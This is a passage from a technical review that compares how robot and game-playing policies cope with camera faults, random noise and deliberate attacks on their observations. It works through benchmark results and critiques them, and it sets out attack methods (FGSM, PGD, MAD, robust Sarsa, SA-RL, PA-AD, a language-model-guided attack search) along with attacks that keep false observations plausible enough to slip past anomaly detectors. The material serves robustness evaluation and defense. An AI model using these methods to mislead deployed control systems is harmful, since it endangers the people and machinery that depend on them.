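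Other results make it hard to believe that the corruption itself is responsible. π0.5 succeeded in 75.5% of episodes with one extra object in the scene and 93.0% with five. *StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tested π0.5 on LIBERO with JPEG compression. At the harshest of five levels, the model averaged about 95% over the four groups of tasks, against 97% with clean images. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, but that seems unlikely to account for a 20-point gap at a much weaker setting.

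One possible cause is the benchmark's limit of 220 steps per episode, since a corruption that only slows the arm could then count as a failure. But it is unclear why one extra object would slow the arm more than five would. An unreported difference between the clean and perturbed runs seems at least as likely. Until someone finds the cause, the changes from mild to strong settings are better evidence than the drop from clean to mild, and the headline drops of 34 to 45 points are probably too large.

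### Ten policies by type of change

*LIBERO-Plus* tests ten models under seven types of change. Its "sensor noise" category consists of blur, fog and textured-glass distortion, with no random pixel noise. Three other categories alter what the cameras record but not the task: camera position, lighting, and the textures of walls and tables. The bottom row of the table, again calculated from the published scores, gives the rank correlation between each column and the clean score.

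| Model | Clean (%) | Blur and fog (%) | Camera moved (%) | Lighting (%) | Textures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four groups | 97.6 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 91.6 | 83.6 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 73.8 | 58.3 | 87.9 | 90.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 76.7 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 51.4 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 92.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 25.3 | 4.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 |
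| π0 | 94.2 | 79.4 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 17.6 | 4.0 | 31.0 | 50.5 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 75.8 | 66.4 | 73.0 | 67.7 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 12.2 | 0.3 | 29.4 | 14.5 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 19.3 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 |
| *Rank correlation with clean score* | | *0.56* | *0.59* | *0.87* | *0.85* |

Clean scores predict the models' ranking well under changes in lighting and texture, but much less well under blur and changes in camera position. In the clearest reversal, UniVLA's clean score is almost ten points higher than π0-fast's, but under blur and fog UniVLA succeeds in 25.3% of episodes and π0-fast in 75.8%. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. The ten models are less varied than they might appear, since RIPT-VLA and two others are variants of OpenVLA-OFT.

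The remaining categories don't corrupt observations. Moving or adding objects changes the true state, and rewording changes the instruction. Starting the arm in a different pose also changes the state, so a model can fail even with perfect sensors. The new pose lowered every model's score by 45 to 88 points, in most cases more than blur did.

Fei and colleagues also applied changes in pairs to OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each condition. They measured interaction as a covariance, which is negative exactly when the retention ratio under both changes is lower than the product of the two separate ratios. For example, if a policy kept 80% of its success under blur and 70% under a new camera position, the product would be 56%, and a negative covariance would mean that it kept less than 56% under both. They consistently found negative values. Real faults can coincide, such as when a knock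 moves a camera and puts it out of focus, so even a full set of single-fault scores may be too optimistic.

The benchmark's five difficulty levels don't show how fast performance declines as a sensor gets worse, because Fei and colleagues assigned each altered task to a level by counting how many of four tested models solved it. Average success therefore has to fall from one level to the next, whatever the strength of the blur. They also removed tasks that all or most models solved, which lowers the scores on the final benchmark somewhat.

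### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

Severity levels fixed in advance give a clearer view. Fu and colleagues applied 19 types of image corruption at levels 3, 4 and 5 of a five-level scale borrowed from image recognition. Each result is a success rate over 500 episodes. They tested four published models and their own, StableVLA, which is a modified VLA-Adapter. (They left out one slow-to-compute corruption, glass blur, on three of the four groups of tasks.) Averaging the four groups gives:

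| Model | Clean (%) | Level 3 (%) | Level 4 (%) | Level 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.8 | 87.2 | 78.9 | 62.7 |
| StableVLA | 96.7 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 67.4 |
| VLA-Adapter | 96.2 | 76.9 | 58.3 | 40.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.6 | 86.0 | 74.9 | 58.9 |
| OpenVLA | 69.8 | 29.6 | 18.6 | 10.2 |

The first four models are within 1.2 points of one another on clean images but up to 27 points apart at level 5. OpenVLA is worst on clean images and at every level, so the clean score does identify the one clearly weaker model. The level 3 figure for π0.5 is probably about a point too low because the published average includes an 8.2% that is almost certainly 98.2% with a digit missing. The detailed results list that 8.2% for Goal tasks under changed brightness, followed by 97.2% and 97.0% at the two harsher levels.

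These averages decline fairly smoothly, but results for single corruptions often don't:

| Model and tasks | Corruption | Clean (%) | Level 3 (%) | Level 4 (%) | Level 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter, Object | Low contrast | 96.8 | 88.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5, Object | Gaussian blur | 99.4 | 88.8 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5, Spatial | Gaussian noise | 98.4 | 98.4 | 92.0 | 29.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | Zoom blur | 96.8 | 87.4 | 77.6 | 69.6 |
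| VLA-Adapter, Object | JPEG compression | 96.8 | 98.4 | 98.8 | 98.8 |

VLA-Adapter went from 88.6% success at contrast level 3 to complete failure at the next level, so a tester who stopped at level 3 would have had no warning. The levels are not evenly spaced in any physical unit, so the result shows only that the drop occurs somewhere between the two settings, and finding where would take more tests in between.

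An average score can hide large differences between corruptions. VLA-Adapter's average success rate on Object tasks at level 5 is 29.3%, but almost none of the 18 corruptions produced a rate close to that. The model never succeeded under eight of them, and it succeeded in at least 80% of episodes under four others (brightness, saturation, JPEG compression and pixelation).

Fu and colleagues also tested three of the models on a real two-armed robot, with noise or blur added to the images, oil on the lens or a plastic cover over it. They ran ten trials per task in each condition and reported that StableVLA lost the fewest points in all four tasks. It also started lower. Subtracting the average losses from the clean scores gives the success rate that an operator would see:

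| Task | π0.5, clean → corrupted (%) | StableVLA, clean → corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 100 → 70 | 80 → 63 |
| Throw basketball | 80 → 44 | 60 → 42 |
| Pour water | 70 → 40 | 40 → 28 |
| Pack doll | 80 → 38 | 60 → 46 |

π0.5 still did better under corruption in three of the four tasks, as its clean scores would predict, though the gap for throwing the ball is tiny. With ten trials per condition, one lucky attempt is worth ten points, so only the larger differences mean much.

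### Reinforcement-learning agents under stress

*ARCUS-H* (Zinebi, 2026), the largest comparison for agents trained by trial and error, found a much lower headline correlation of 0.24 between an agent's clean reward and its "stability" under stress. It tested 51 combinations of task and training algorithm with ten seeds each, for a total of 979,200 episodes. The 12 tasks include simulated walking robots and Atari games.

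The post announcing the *ARCUS-H* results gives two figures for the share of variation in stability that clean reward explains: 3.7% in a heading and 5.7% a few lines later. The second is about right, because the share explained is the square of the correlation, and 0.24 squared is 0.058. According to the post, clean return fails to capture the other 94.3% of the variation in how an agent behaves under sensor noise, actuator failure or reward corruption. This is not a result about sensor noise, for several reasons.

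The stability score combines five measures: competence, policy consistency, stability over time, reliability of observations, and change in how random the actions are. It is not the same as the agent's return under stress. An agent that moved more cautiously to adapt to a noisy sensor could keep most of its reward and still score as unstable.

The score also mixes sensor noise with actuator faults and corrupted rewards. The tested agents were already trained and chose actions only from observations, so a corrupted reward could change the recorded score but not their behaviour. In the March 2026 version of *ARCUS-H*, the main evidence that reward and stability diverge was a correlation of 0.14 under reversed rewards, which is not evidence about how agents perform with faulty observations.

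Pooling different tasks is another problem, because some tasks may be more fragile than others whichever agent is playing. The pooled correlation could then be low even if clean reward predicted stability well among agents for the same task. The earlier version found that agents collapsed in 66% to 84% of cases in MuJoCo, a physics simulator used for walking robots, compared with 33% to 69% in simpler control problems. Correlations within each task would show whether this happened, and someone choosing an agent needs those correlations.

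The figure's precision is also doubtful. Its reported confidence interval (0.11 to 0.35) and p-value (about 0.0001) come from 255 observations, five for each of the 51 combinations. The p-value is consistent with a calculation that treats all 255 as independent. If there are only 51 independent cases, the interval widens to roughly −0.04 to 0.48, which is compatible with no relationship or a moderate one.

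The results for single stressors are more relevant. Under observation noise, agents trained with soft actor-critic (SAC) collapsed in 92.5% of cases and agents trained with twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) in 61.0%, on the same tasks and with the same training budget. An earlier pilot gave almost the same figures. SAC rewards an agent for keeping its actions somewhat random during training. TD3 trains a deterministic policy and adds small random changes to the actions it uses when estimating future rewards. Zinebi attributes SAC's higher collapse rate to its reward for randomness and TD3's lower rate to its added noise. The published results include no test of either explanation. An obvious test would be to train SAC agents with different weights on randomness and see whether the collapse rate changes.

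"Collapse" here means that an agent's stability score has fallen below a threshold, which the software sets for each run from the agent's behaviour before the stress begins. An agent that normally behaves very steadily may therefore get a stricter threshold. A collapse rate of 92.5% doesn't mean that SAC agents lost 92.5% of their reward, or even that they always lost more reward than TD3 agents.

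The same caution applies to the Atari results. Agents with the same network design and image processing collapsed in 42% of cases in Pong and 13% in Space Invaders. Zinebi attributes the difference to what the networks had learned to represent. A simpler explanation would be that small errors matter more in Pong, where a slight error in the paddle's position can lose a point, than in Space Invaders, where a player can often miss a shot and fire again. The post reports no experiment that would separate the two explanations.

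### What makes equally good policies differ?

A clean score doesn't show which inputs an agent relies on. Two policies can solve the same task when one relies mainly on an overhead camera and the other mainly on a wrist camera, and a fault in either camera will then hurt one policy more than the other. Researchers have tested this explanation more directly than any other, by removing inputs. When Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera, success fell to nearly zero. When they blacked out only the camera overlooking the scene, three models still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of episodes.

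They also trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera. The closest comparison is the standard two-camera version that was also trained on all four groups of tasks together. The version without the wrist camera scored 2.3 points lower on clean images, 25 points lower under blur and fog, and 41 points lower when the overview camera moved. A clean test therefore greatly understates how much the wrist camera helps under these disturbances.

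A policy can also seem robust because it ignores an input. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on Object tasks with a blank instruction as with the real one. When Fei and colleagues named a different object in the instruction, success fell to nearly zero, and in the examples they inspected, the arm usually went for the original target. A high score with corrupted instructions therefore didn't show that the model understood instructions. Similarly, the coin-flipping policy in the three-state problem was unaffected by false observations because it ignored observations altogether.

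Wrong readings can be worse than missing ones. *LIBERO-MOR* replaces missing body readings with zeros at its strongest setting. In a separate test, it adds noise with a standard deviation of five centimetres and 15 degrees to the reported hand position. UniVLA succeeded in 55.0% of episodes with the readings missing and 11.0% with the noise. GR00T's figures were 64.5% and 16.5%. This resembles the gap between black and frozen cameras. A policy may be able to ignore a constant zero more easily than a plausible but false position. The noise may also have affected something besides the policy's input, such as the software that controls the arm. TBD-VLA did worse with the readings missing (0.5%) than with the noise (32.5%), so neither fault is always worse.

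Experiments also support the claim that what an agent relies on depends partly on its training data. Fei and colleagues further trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with varied cameras, lighting, textures, image noise, instructions and extra objects. On the final version of their benchmark, success rose from 78.6% to 89.3% under blur and fog, and from 55.6% to 92.8% with the camera moved. The training runs included the same types of change as the test, though not the exact settings. *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model Against Multi-Modal Perturbations* (Guo et al., 2026) also reports gains from training for robustness.

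The network's design may also matter. Fu and colleagues compared a model's internal signals for clean and corrupted images at successive stages of processing. Much of the damage appeared at the projector, a small component that converts the image-processing network's output into a form the language model can use. StableVLA uses a different projector, which measures how strongly image features vary together and suppresses those that look like unrelated noise. With that change, the score at level 5 on LIBERO rose from 40.3% to 67.4%, while the clean score barely changed.

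The projector probably accounts for some of the advantage, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because StableVLA also had its own round of image-and-language training and its developers chose some settings separately for each group of tasks. On CALVIN, a benchmark that counts how many of five consecutive tasks a robot completes, the advantage at level 5 was only 1.51 to 1.44.

Memory is a plausible cause, but none of these studies isolates its effect. An agent with memory can average out random noise and keep track of a cup when something briefly blocks the view. AVA-VLA keeps a history of the task, yet it did worse under corrupted observations than GR00T, which had the same clean score. The two models differ in too many other ways for this to be evidence that memory doesn't help. A fair test would train the same policy with and without access to past observations.

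Closed-loop errors could also turn a small difference between policies into a large one. Suh and colleagues directly observed errors building up when they froze a robot's wrist camera. The results by task length fit this explanation. OpenVLA-OFT's clean scores were 92.6% on Spatial tasks and 94.4% on Long tasks, but at level 5 they fell to 72.1% and 40.3%. Multiplying success rates across steps would produce much of that gap. If each of two steps succeeds 72% of the time, both succeed only 52% of the time. But length can't be the whole cause, because at level 5 VLA-Adapter did about as badly on Object tasks, which involve moving one item to a basket, as on Long tasks.

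## How much more damage does a deliberate attack do than random noise?

Deliberate attacks usually do much more damage than random noise. When Li, Lv and colleagues tested four simulated legged robots, the strongest of five deliberate attacks reduced reward 9 to 163 times as much as random noise of the same maximum size did. The top of that range is not very informative, because noise reduced two of the robots' rewards by only about 1%, and almost any real loss is many times larger than that. Attackers can do more damage because they can make many tiny errors push in the same direction and can plan ahead, so that one error sets up a worse one.

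### Errors that add up instead of cancelling

Suppose an agent scores an action by a weighted sum of its $d$ input numbers, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$. All the weights have the same size $w$, but some are positive and some negative. A tester adds either ε or −ε to each input at random. Each change moves the score up or down by $w\varepsilon$, and most of these movements cancel. The total averages zero, with a standard deviation of

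$$w\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$$

An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract it wherever the weight is negative. Nothing cancels, so the score moves by

$$w\varepsilon d$$

The attack is therefore √d times as strong as typical noise, even though both change every input by the same amount. For an Atari agent that sees four 84 × 84 images, d is 28,224 and the ratio is 168. An attack with a budget of 0.001 would move the score as far as random changes of 0.168 to every pixel, which would look like heavy static. Many noise tests draw each error uniformly between −ε and ε instead of always using the full ε. This weakens the noise by a factor of √3 and raises the ratio to 291.

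Deep networks follow this rule only roughly. They are more sensitive to some inputs than to others, and for unequal weights the ratio becomes

$$\frac{\sum_i |w_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

With d inputs, this ratio equals √d when all the weights have the same size and falls to 1 when only one input matters. A network that relied equally on 400 pixels and ignored the rest would have a ratio of 20. A network's sensitivities change with its input, so the most damaging direction for a tiny change may not be the most damaging for a larger one. If the agent always picks the highest-scoring action, a shift in the scores has no effect until a different action scores highest.

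The rule predicts a much smaller gap for robots that read a few joint angles and speeds. Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot, has 11 input numbers, which gives a ratio of 3.3, or 5.7 for evenly spread noise. Yet the strongest attack in the tests by Li, Lv and colleagues reduced Hopper's reward by 19 times as much as noise did. Reward doesn't fall in proportion to the error, since one bad step can topple the robot. The strongest attacks also take later steps into account.

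### Choosing a false observation

Most attacks on neural networks use a gradient, which measures how fast some quantity changes as each input increases. The attacker first picks a quantity $L$ to increase, such as the probability that the agent won't choose its preferred action. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) then changes every input by the full budget in whichever direction raises $L$:

$$\hat o = o + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_o L(o)\big)$$

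This is the best possible attack on the weighted sum above, but for a deep network it is a guess based on the slope at the true observation. Huang and colleagues used this method in their early attacks on Atari agents.

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the slope after each one:

$$o^{k+1} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(o)}\Big(o^k + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_o L(o^k)\big)\Big)$$

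Π moves any observation outside the budget back to the nearest permitted one. PGD usually finds stronger perturbations than FGSM with the same budget, but it takes one gradient calculation per step.

FGSM and PGD are search techniques, and how much harm they do also depends on the choice of $L$. One option is to use a *critic*, a network that estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Many training methods produce one as a by-product. A critic-based attack looks for the false observation that leads the agent to the action with the lowest estimate:

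$$\min_{\hat s \in B(s)} Q\big(s, \pi(\hat s)\big)$$

This attack aims directly at harm, but its success depends on the critic's accuracy. A critic trained mostly on sensible actions may give poor estimates for bad ones.

The *maximal action difference* (MAD) attack doesn't need a critic. It looks for the false observation that changes the agent's action probabilities the most, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

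$$\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)$$

MAD's weakness is that a large change in behaviour can be harmless. For example, swerving on an empty road changes a car's action a great deal but does almost no harm.

The *robust Sarsa* (RS) attack works like the earlier critic-based attack but uses a better critic. The attacker watches the agent act and trains a new estimate of $Q$, with an added penalty that keeps the estimate stable under small changes. The learning rule, Sarsa, is named for the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. Zhang and colleagues proposed both MAD and RS in 2020, in the paper that introduced the SA-MDP.

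### Why planning ahead does more harm

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, describe attacks like these as myopic because they choose each false observation separately. This applies even to critic-based attacks, although $Q$ includes future rewards, because an ordinary critic estimates those rewards on the assumption that the agent will see accurately from the next step onwards. It therefore can't identify positions that are safe for an agent with working sensors but dangerous for one under continued attack.

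In a made-up example, a robot walks along a raised path with two lanes and a drop beside the left lane. It earns 1 for each step at full speed and 0.5 for each slow step, and it earns nothing after a fall. With γ = 0.99 and accurate observations, its value is 100 in either lane. At each step, an attacker can make the robot either slow down or drift one lane to the left.

When the robot is in the right lane, the critic assigns a value of 0.5 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.5 to a slow step and 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 to a drift to the left. The critic-based attacker therefore slows the robot at every step, which halves its return to 50. An attacker that plans makes the robot drift left once, which doesn't reduce the immediate reward, and then makes it drift again, over the edge, which reduces the return to 1.

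An attacker can learn to plan in this way through reinforcement learning. In theory, a fixed policy's strongest adversary solves an ordinary MDP. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) turned this result into a practical attack in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, and later papers call the attack SA-RL. A second neural network reads the true state and outputs a change to each of the agent's inputs. These changes are clipped to the budget before the agent sees the altered inputs, and the second network receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Over many episodes, it learns which sequences of false observations do the most damage.

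SA-RL needs the true states, the rewards and many practice runs against the agent, but not the agent's internal parameters. On two of the robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that robust Sarsa made the robot stop moving, while SA-RL could make it run backwards and collect a negative return. Researchers still use the approach, for example in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026).

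An agent without a neural network can be just as vulnerable, as in the three-state problem. Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested an agent with an exactly computed optimal policy in a small grid world, where the adversary could misreport the agent's position only as a neighbouring cell. The agent still ran into a trap repeatedly and never reached its target.

For image-based agents, SA-RL's task is much harder. Its network has to output a change for each of an Atari agent's 28,224 inputs at every step, and learn from reward alone which combinations do harm. Sun and colleagues divide the work between two programs in a method called PA-AD. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, decides how to shift the agent's behaviour. An "actor", which uses gradients and needs no training, finds a false observation that causes that shift. If the agent always takes its highest-rated action, the director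 simply names an action $\hat a$, and the actor looks for

$$\arg\max_{\tilde s \in B(s)} \Big[\pi(\hat a|\tilde s) - \max_{a \neq \hat a} \pi(a|\tilde s)\Big]$$

This is the permitted observation that gives $\hat a$ the largest margin over the next-ranked action. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the director has far less to learn than SA-RL's network does.

Sun and colleagues proved that the best possible director yields the strongest adversary. The proof assumes that the actor always finds the best false observation, but in practice the actor uses an approximate gradient search. PA-AD also needs access to the agent's parameters. If an agent scores high under a PA-AD or SA-RL attack, it may be robust, or the attacker may be poorly trained.

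Newer attacks link each false observation to the ones before it. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) generate perturbations with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that uses the episode's recent history. They report an improvement of about 3% over an earlier attack that already used future rewards. Researchers have also designed attacks that keep observations plausible over time, so the lack of an alarm from an anomaly detector is weak evidence that an agent's observations are true. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) describes one such attack, which increases safety violations while preserving task reward.

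### Passing one test and failing the next

Li, Lv and colleagues tested the same agents against random noise and five attacks. They trained 17 agents for each task using ordinary proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method, with no protection against attacks, and reported the median. Within each row, the noise and all five attacks have the same L-infinity budget.

| Robot | ε | Clean | Random | Critic | MAD | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
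|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,081 | 2,923 | 2,035 | 1,763 | 756 | 79 | 823 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,662 | 4,628 | 4,584 | 4,507 | 1,062 | 719 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 5,048 | 4,463 | 3,281 | 918 | 1,049 | −213 | −69 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,381 | 5,329 | 4,696 | 1,768 | 1,097 | −1,398 | −3,107 |

HalfCheetah kept 88% of its reward under random noise but only 18% under MAD, and SA-RL pushed its return below zero. Walker2d kept 97% under MAD, more than HalfCheetah kept under random noise. But with the same budget, RS cut Walker2d's return to 1,062 and PA-AD cut it to 336, or 7% of the clean score, so a tester who stopped at MAD would have wrongly judged it almost immune.

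No single attack was the strongest in every environment. PA-AD did the most damage on Walker2d and Ant, but on Hopper the agent scored 79 under SA-RL and 823 under PA-AD. MAD did slightly more damage than RS on HalfCheetah and far less on Walker2d. The lowest score in a table row is therefore only an upper limit on the agent's true worst-case score, and some agents reported to be robust have since failed against stronger attacks.

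A noise test can even rank agents in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested another PPO agent on Walker2d with the same budget. Sun and colleagues later used PA-AD to attack what appears to be the same agent, as the other scores they report for it match Zhang's. The first row below combines results from both papers.

| Walker2d agent | Clean | Random | Critic | MAD | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
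|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2021) | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| Li, Lv and colleagues | 4,662 | 4,628 | 4,584 | 4,507 | 1,062 | 719 | 336 |

The two agents have similar clean scores and the same training algorithm. Under noise, the first lost a third of its reward and the second lost less than 1%. The second agent also did much better under the critic-based and MAD attacks, but worse under all three stronger attacks. The teams ran their attacks separately, so some of the reversal could come from better attackers in the later study. Even so, choosing the second agent for a hostile setting based on its noise test result would have been a mistake.

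The ranking of attacks by strength changes again for agents that take images as input. Sun and colleagues attacked Atari agents trained with deep Q-learning and averaged each score over 1,000 episodes. The "best action" column shows a gradient attack that lowers the probability of the agent's preferred action, the same objective Huang and colleagues used.

| Game | ε | Clean | Random | Best action | MAD | SA-RL | PA-AD |
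|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 | 15 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 53 | 95 | 94 | 19 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 22 | 34 | 9 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 36,074 | 43,615 | 0 |

In Pong, the agent won every point under random noise and lost every point under PA-AD with the same budget. SA-RL, one of the two strongest attacks on the legged robots, barely affected any of these agents, and had not learned an effective attack in the number of training steps that PA-AD needed. A simple gradient attack did far more damage than SA-RL. Sun and colleagues tested 13 combinations of game and agent. Random noise reduced the reward by less than 5% in 12 of them, and PA-AD was the most damaging attack in all 13, though twice by a very small margin.

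The budgets in the table are no larger than the 0.001 that Huang and colleagues used, so an attacker would again have to write directly to the network's input. The results show how fragile the networks are, but not what an attacker with a sticker or a laser pointer could do.

### Agents with a learned world model

A *world model* is a network that predicts how a scene will change after each action. Agents in the Dreamer family use one to practise on imagined sequences during training. When they act, they keep a running internal summary of what they have seen and use it to choose each action. A false image can therefore corrupt this summary and affect both the current action and later ones.

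Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, attacked four Dreamer variants on 20 simulated tasks. Ten involve a robot arm, and the other ten include balancing, walking and catching a ball. The attacks had full access to the agents and used one or ten gradient steps. They pursued five different objectives:

- change the agent's action probabilities as much as possible
- make its choice of action more random
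- lower the critic's estimate of how well things are going
- push the internal summary away from its correct value
- make the summary conflict with what the world model had predicted

Each result is an average over 20 runs. The ten-step attack used steps of one-tenth of the budget, so an input could reach the limit only if every step pushed it in the same direction. Larger steps might have made the attack stronger.

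The benchmark's robustness score is the area under the curve of performance against ε, scaled so that a perfect result at every budget would be 1. The curve starts at ε = 0, so the score includes clean performance. R2-Dreamer, the most robust variant on average, succeeded in 98% of clean episodes on the arm tasks. Its robustness score there was 0.87 under random noise and averaged 0.56 over the five attacks. On the other ten tasks, its clean score was 93% of the maximum, and its robustness scores were 0.82 and 0.38. Measured by the drop from clean performance to robustness score, the average attack did about four to five times as much damage to R2-Dreamer as random noise did.

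That ratio is much smaller than in the Atari results, probably because the budgets were much larger, at least 0.12 (about 30 brightness levels if the images are on a scale from 0 to 1). The ratio can be enormous at a tiny budget, where noise does almost nothing. It shrinks as the budget grows, because noise becomes harmful too and the attack can't push a success rate below zero. Saying how many times worse attacks are than noise is therefore meaningful only for a stated budget.

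The most damaging objective varied from task to task. Among the 80 combinations of agent and task, lowering the critic's estimate did the most damage in 32, making the actions more random in 28, and changing the action probabilities as much as possible (the MAD objective) in 12. Dreamer agents don't consult the critic when they act, but the critic and the policy read the same internal summary, so a false image that lowers the critic's estimate is likely to disrupt the choice of action too.

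An attacker may not need access to the agent it targets. On one task, Zhang, Tan and colleagues computed false images using one agent and showed them to the other three. Those three had robustness scores of only about 0.23 when the images were made for Dreamer-InfoNCE, and about 0.45 when they were made for the original Dreamer. All four agents share a basic design and training set-up, so the attacks probably transfer more easily between them than they would between unrelated systems.

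### Attacking only some of the time

An attacker who can falsify only a few observations can still succeed by picking the right moments. In the example of the raised path, one false observation is enough to make a robot already in the left lane fall. According to *ARB4WM*, Lin and colleagues had shown by 2017 that attacking only selected frames can disrupt an agent's long-term behaviour.

*ARB4WM* tests fixed schedules on four of its tasks. The table gives robustness scores for two of the agents, averaged over the five attacks.

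| Frames attacked | R2-Dreamer, noise | R2-Dreamer, attacks | Dreamer-InfoNCE, noise | Dreamer-InfoNCE, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| First half of the episode | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Every second frame | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

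Attacks on the first half of an episode did more damage than attacks on the second half, although both falsified the same number of frames. Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute this to the agent's memory, arguing that an early error stays in its internal summary after the attack ends. A simpler possibility is that the attack leaves the robot's body in a bad position, and an agent with no memory would also need time to recover from that. Resetting the summary to its correct value halfway through the episode, without moving the robot, would distinguish between the two explanations.

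Attacks on every fourth frame did little more damage than noise. The accurate frames in between seem to let the agent correct its summary before the next false one arrives. This is reassuring about interference at regular intervals, but less so about a deliberate attacker. The attacks followed a fixed schedule regardless of what the agent was doing, and each false image was designed to have an immediate effect. An attacker who waited for a critical moment, such as when a gripper is about to close, might do much more damage with the same number of frames.

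### Searching for a stronger attack

Every attack has settings, such as the number of gradient steps and restarts, and poor settings can make a fragile agent look robust. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu et al., 2026) automates the search for good settings. For each new task, the program looks up settings that worked on agents with similar internal behaviour. It tries them in short runs, uses a language model to suggest changes based on the results, and repeats the most promising attacks over more episodes. It can choose from five families of attack, or four on Atari, where one was too slow.

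The main results cover DreamerV3 agents on 26 Atari games and 20 control tasks. Guo, Fu and colleagues measure damage as a normalised drop in return:

$$D = \frac{J_{\text{clean}} - J_{\text{attack}}}{|J_{\text{clean}}| + 1}$$

Here $J$ is the average return. A drop of 0 means no damage, and 1 means the agent lost roughly all of its return. The drop can exceed 1 in games where the return can be negative. All three rows below show deliberate attacks, including the first, which picks attack settings at random. The medians come from the published results for each task.

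| How the settings were chosen | Atari, mean | Atari, median | Control, mean | Control, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| From feedback alone | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| *WMAttack* | 1.03 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

One game, Private Eye, inflates the Atari mean for *WMAttack* with a drop of 7.15, but the medians support the same conclusion. The median loss rose from about a third of an agent's return to about four-fifths when the attack had better settings, even though the agents were the same in every row.

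Some of the improvement may come from longer running time, since *WMAttack* took about 45% longer than random choice on Atari and twice as long on the control tasks. The search could also change the budget ε. On Atari, the winning attacks used budgets of 8 to 26 brightness levels, and six exceeded the stated range of 2 to 20. The results show how much damage the search could find, but not how the agents scored at a common budget.

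The search could also concentrate on steps where the agent strongly preferred one action. The winning attack used this option in 23 of the 26 Atari games but in only 7 of the 20 control tasks, so a strong preference doesn't reliably indicate which steps matter most.

The results for individual tasks also show that the share of actions an attack changes is a poor measure of harm. In Reacher Easy, where a two-jointed arm has to touch a target, the winning attack substantially changed 94% of the agent's actions but lowered its return by only 14%. In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a two-part pendulum upright, changing 33% of the actions removed almost all of the return.

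In Freeway, the attack changed more than half of the agent's actions, but its score did not drop at all under any of the three search methods or four families of attack. This is probably because its clean score was already zero and could not fall further, though the agent might instead be perfectly robust.

On a task where a four-legged robot has to run, the agent earned a slightly higher return under three of the five families of attack than with clean observations. A fourth family lowered the return by 64% and the fifth by 93%. *WMAttack* reported the 64% result as the best attack because its scoring formula penalises slow attacks. That is reasonable for someone with many agents to screen and little computing time, but the 93% result better represents the worst case.

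## Does robustness to one kind of corruption carry over to another?

Robustness to one kind of corruption carries over only partly to others. Agents trained to withstand strong attacks usually also cope with random noise of the same size, but some fail when the whole image gets slightly brighter. Protecting one channel, such as the camera, does little to protect others, such as the written instruction or the movements of a robot arm. Most of the evidence comes from agents that researchers trained against one corruption and then tested on several.

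### Three ways to train for robustness

The simplest remedy is to add noise during training:

1. Draw a random corruption, such as pixel noise, blur or a small rotation.
2. Apply it to the observation before the agent sees it.
3. Train the agent as usual, using the rewards or demonstrated actions that belong to the true state.

An agent trained with random noise can learn to cope with it and remain vulnerable to attack, because the noise isn't chosen to exploit the agent's weaknesses. When an agent has many inputs, random errors almost never combine to mislead it the way an attacker's do.

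Another remedy is to penalise changes in behaviour. Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced this method in 2020 along with the SA-MDP. SA-PPO, the version for PPO, works as follows:

1. Run the agent with accurate observations.
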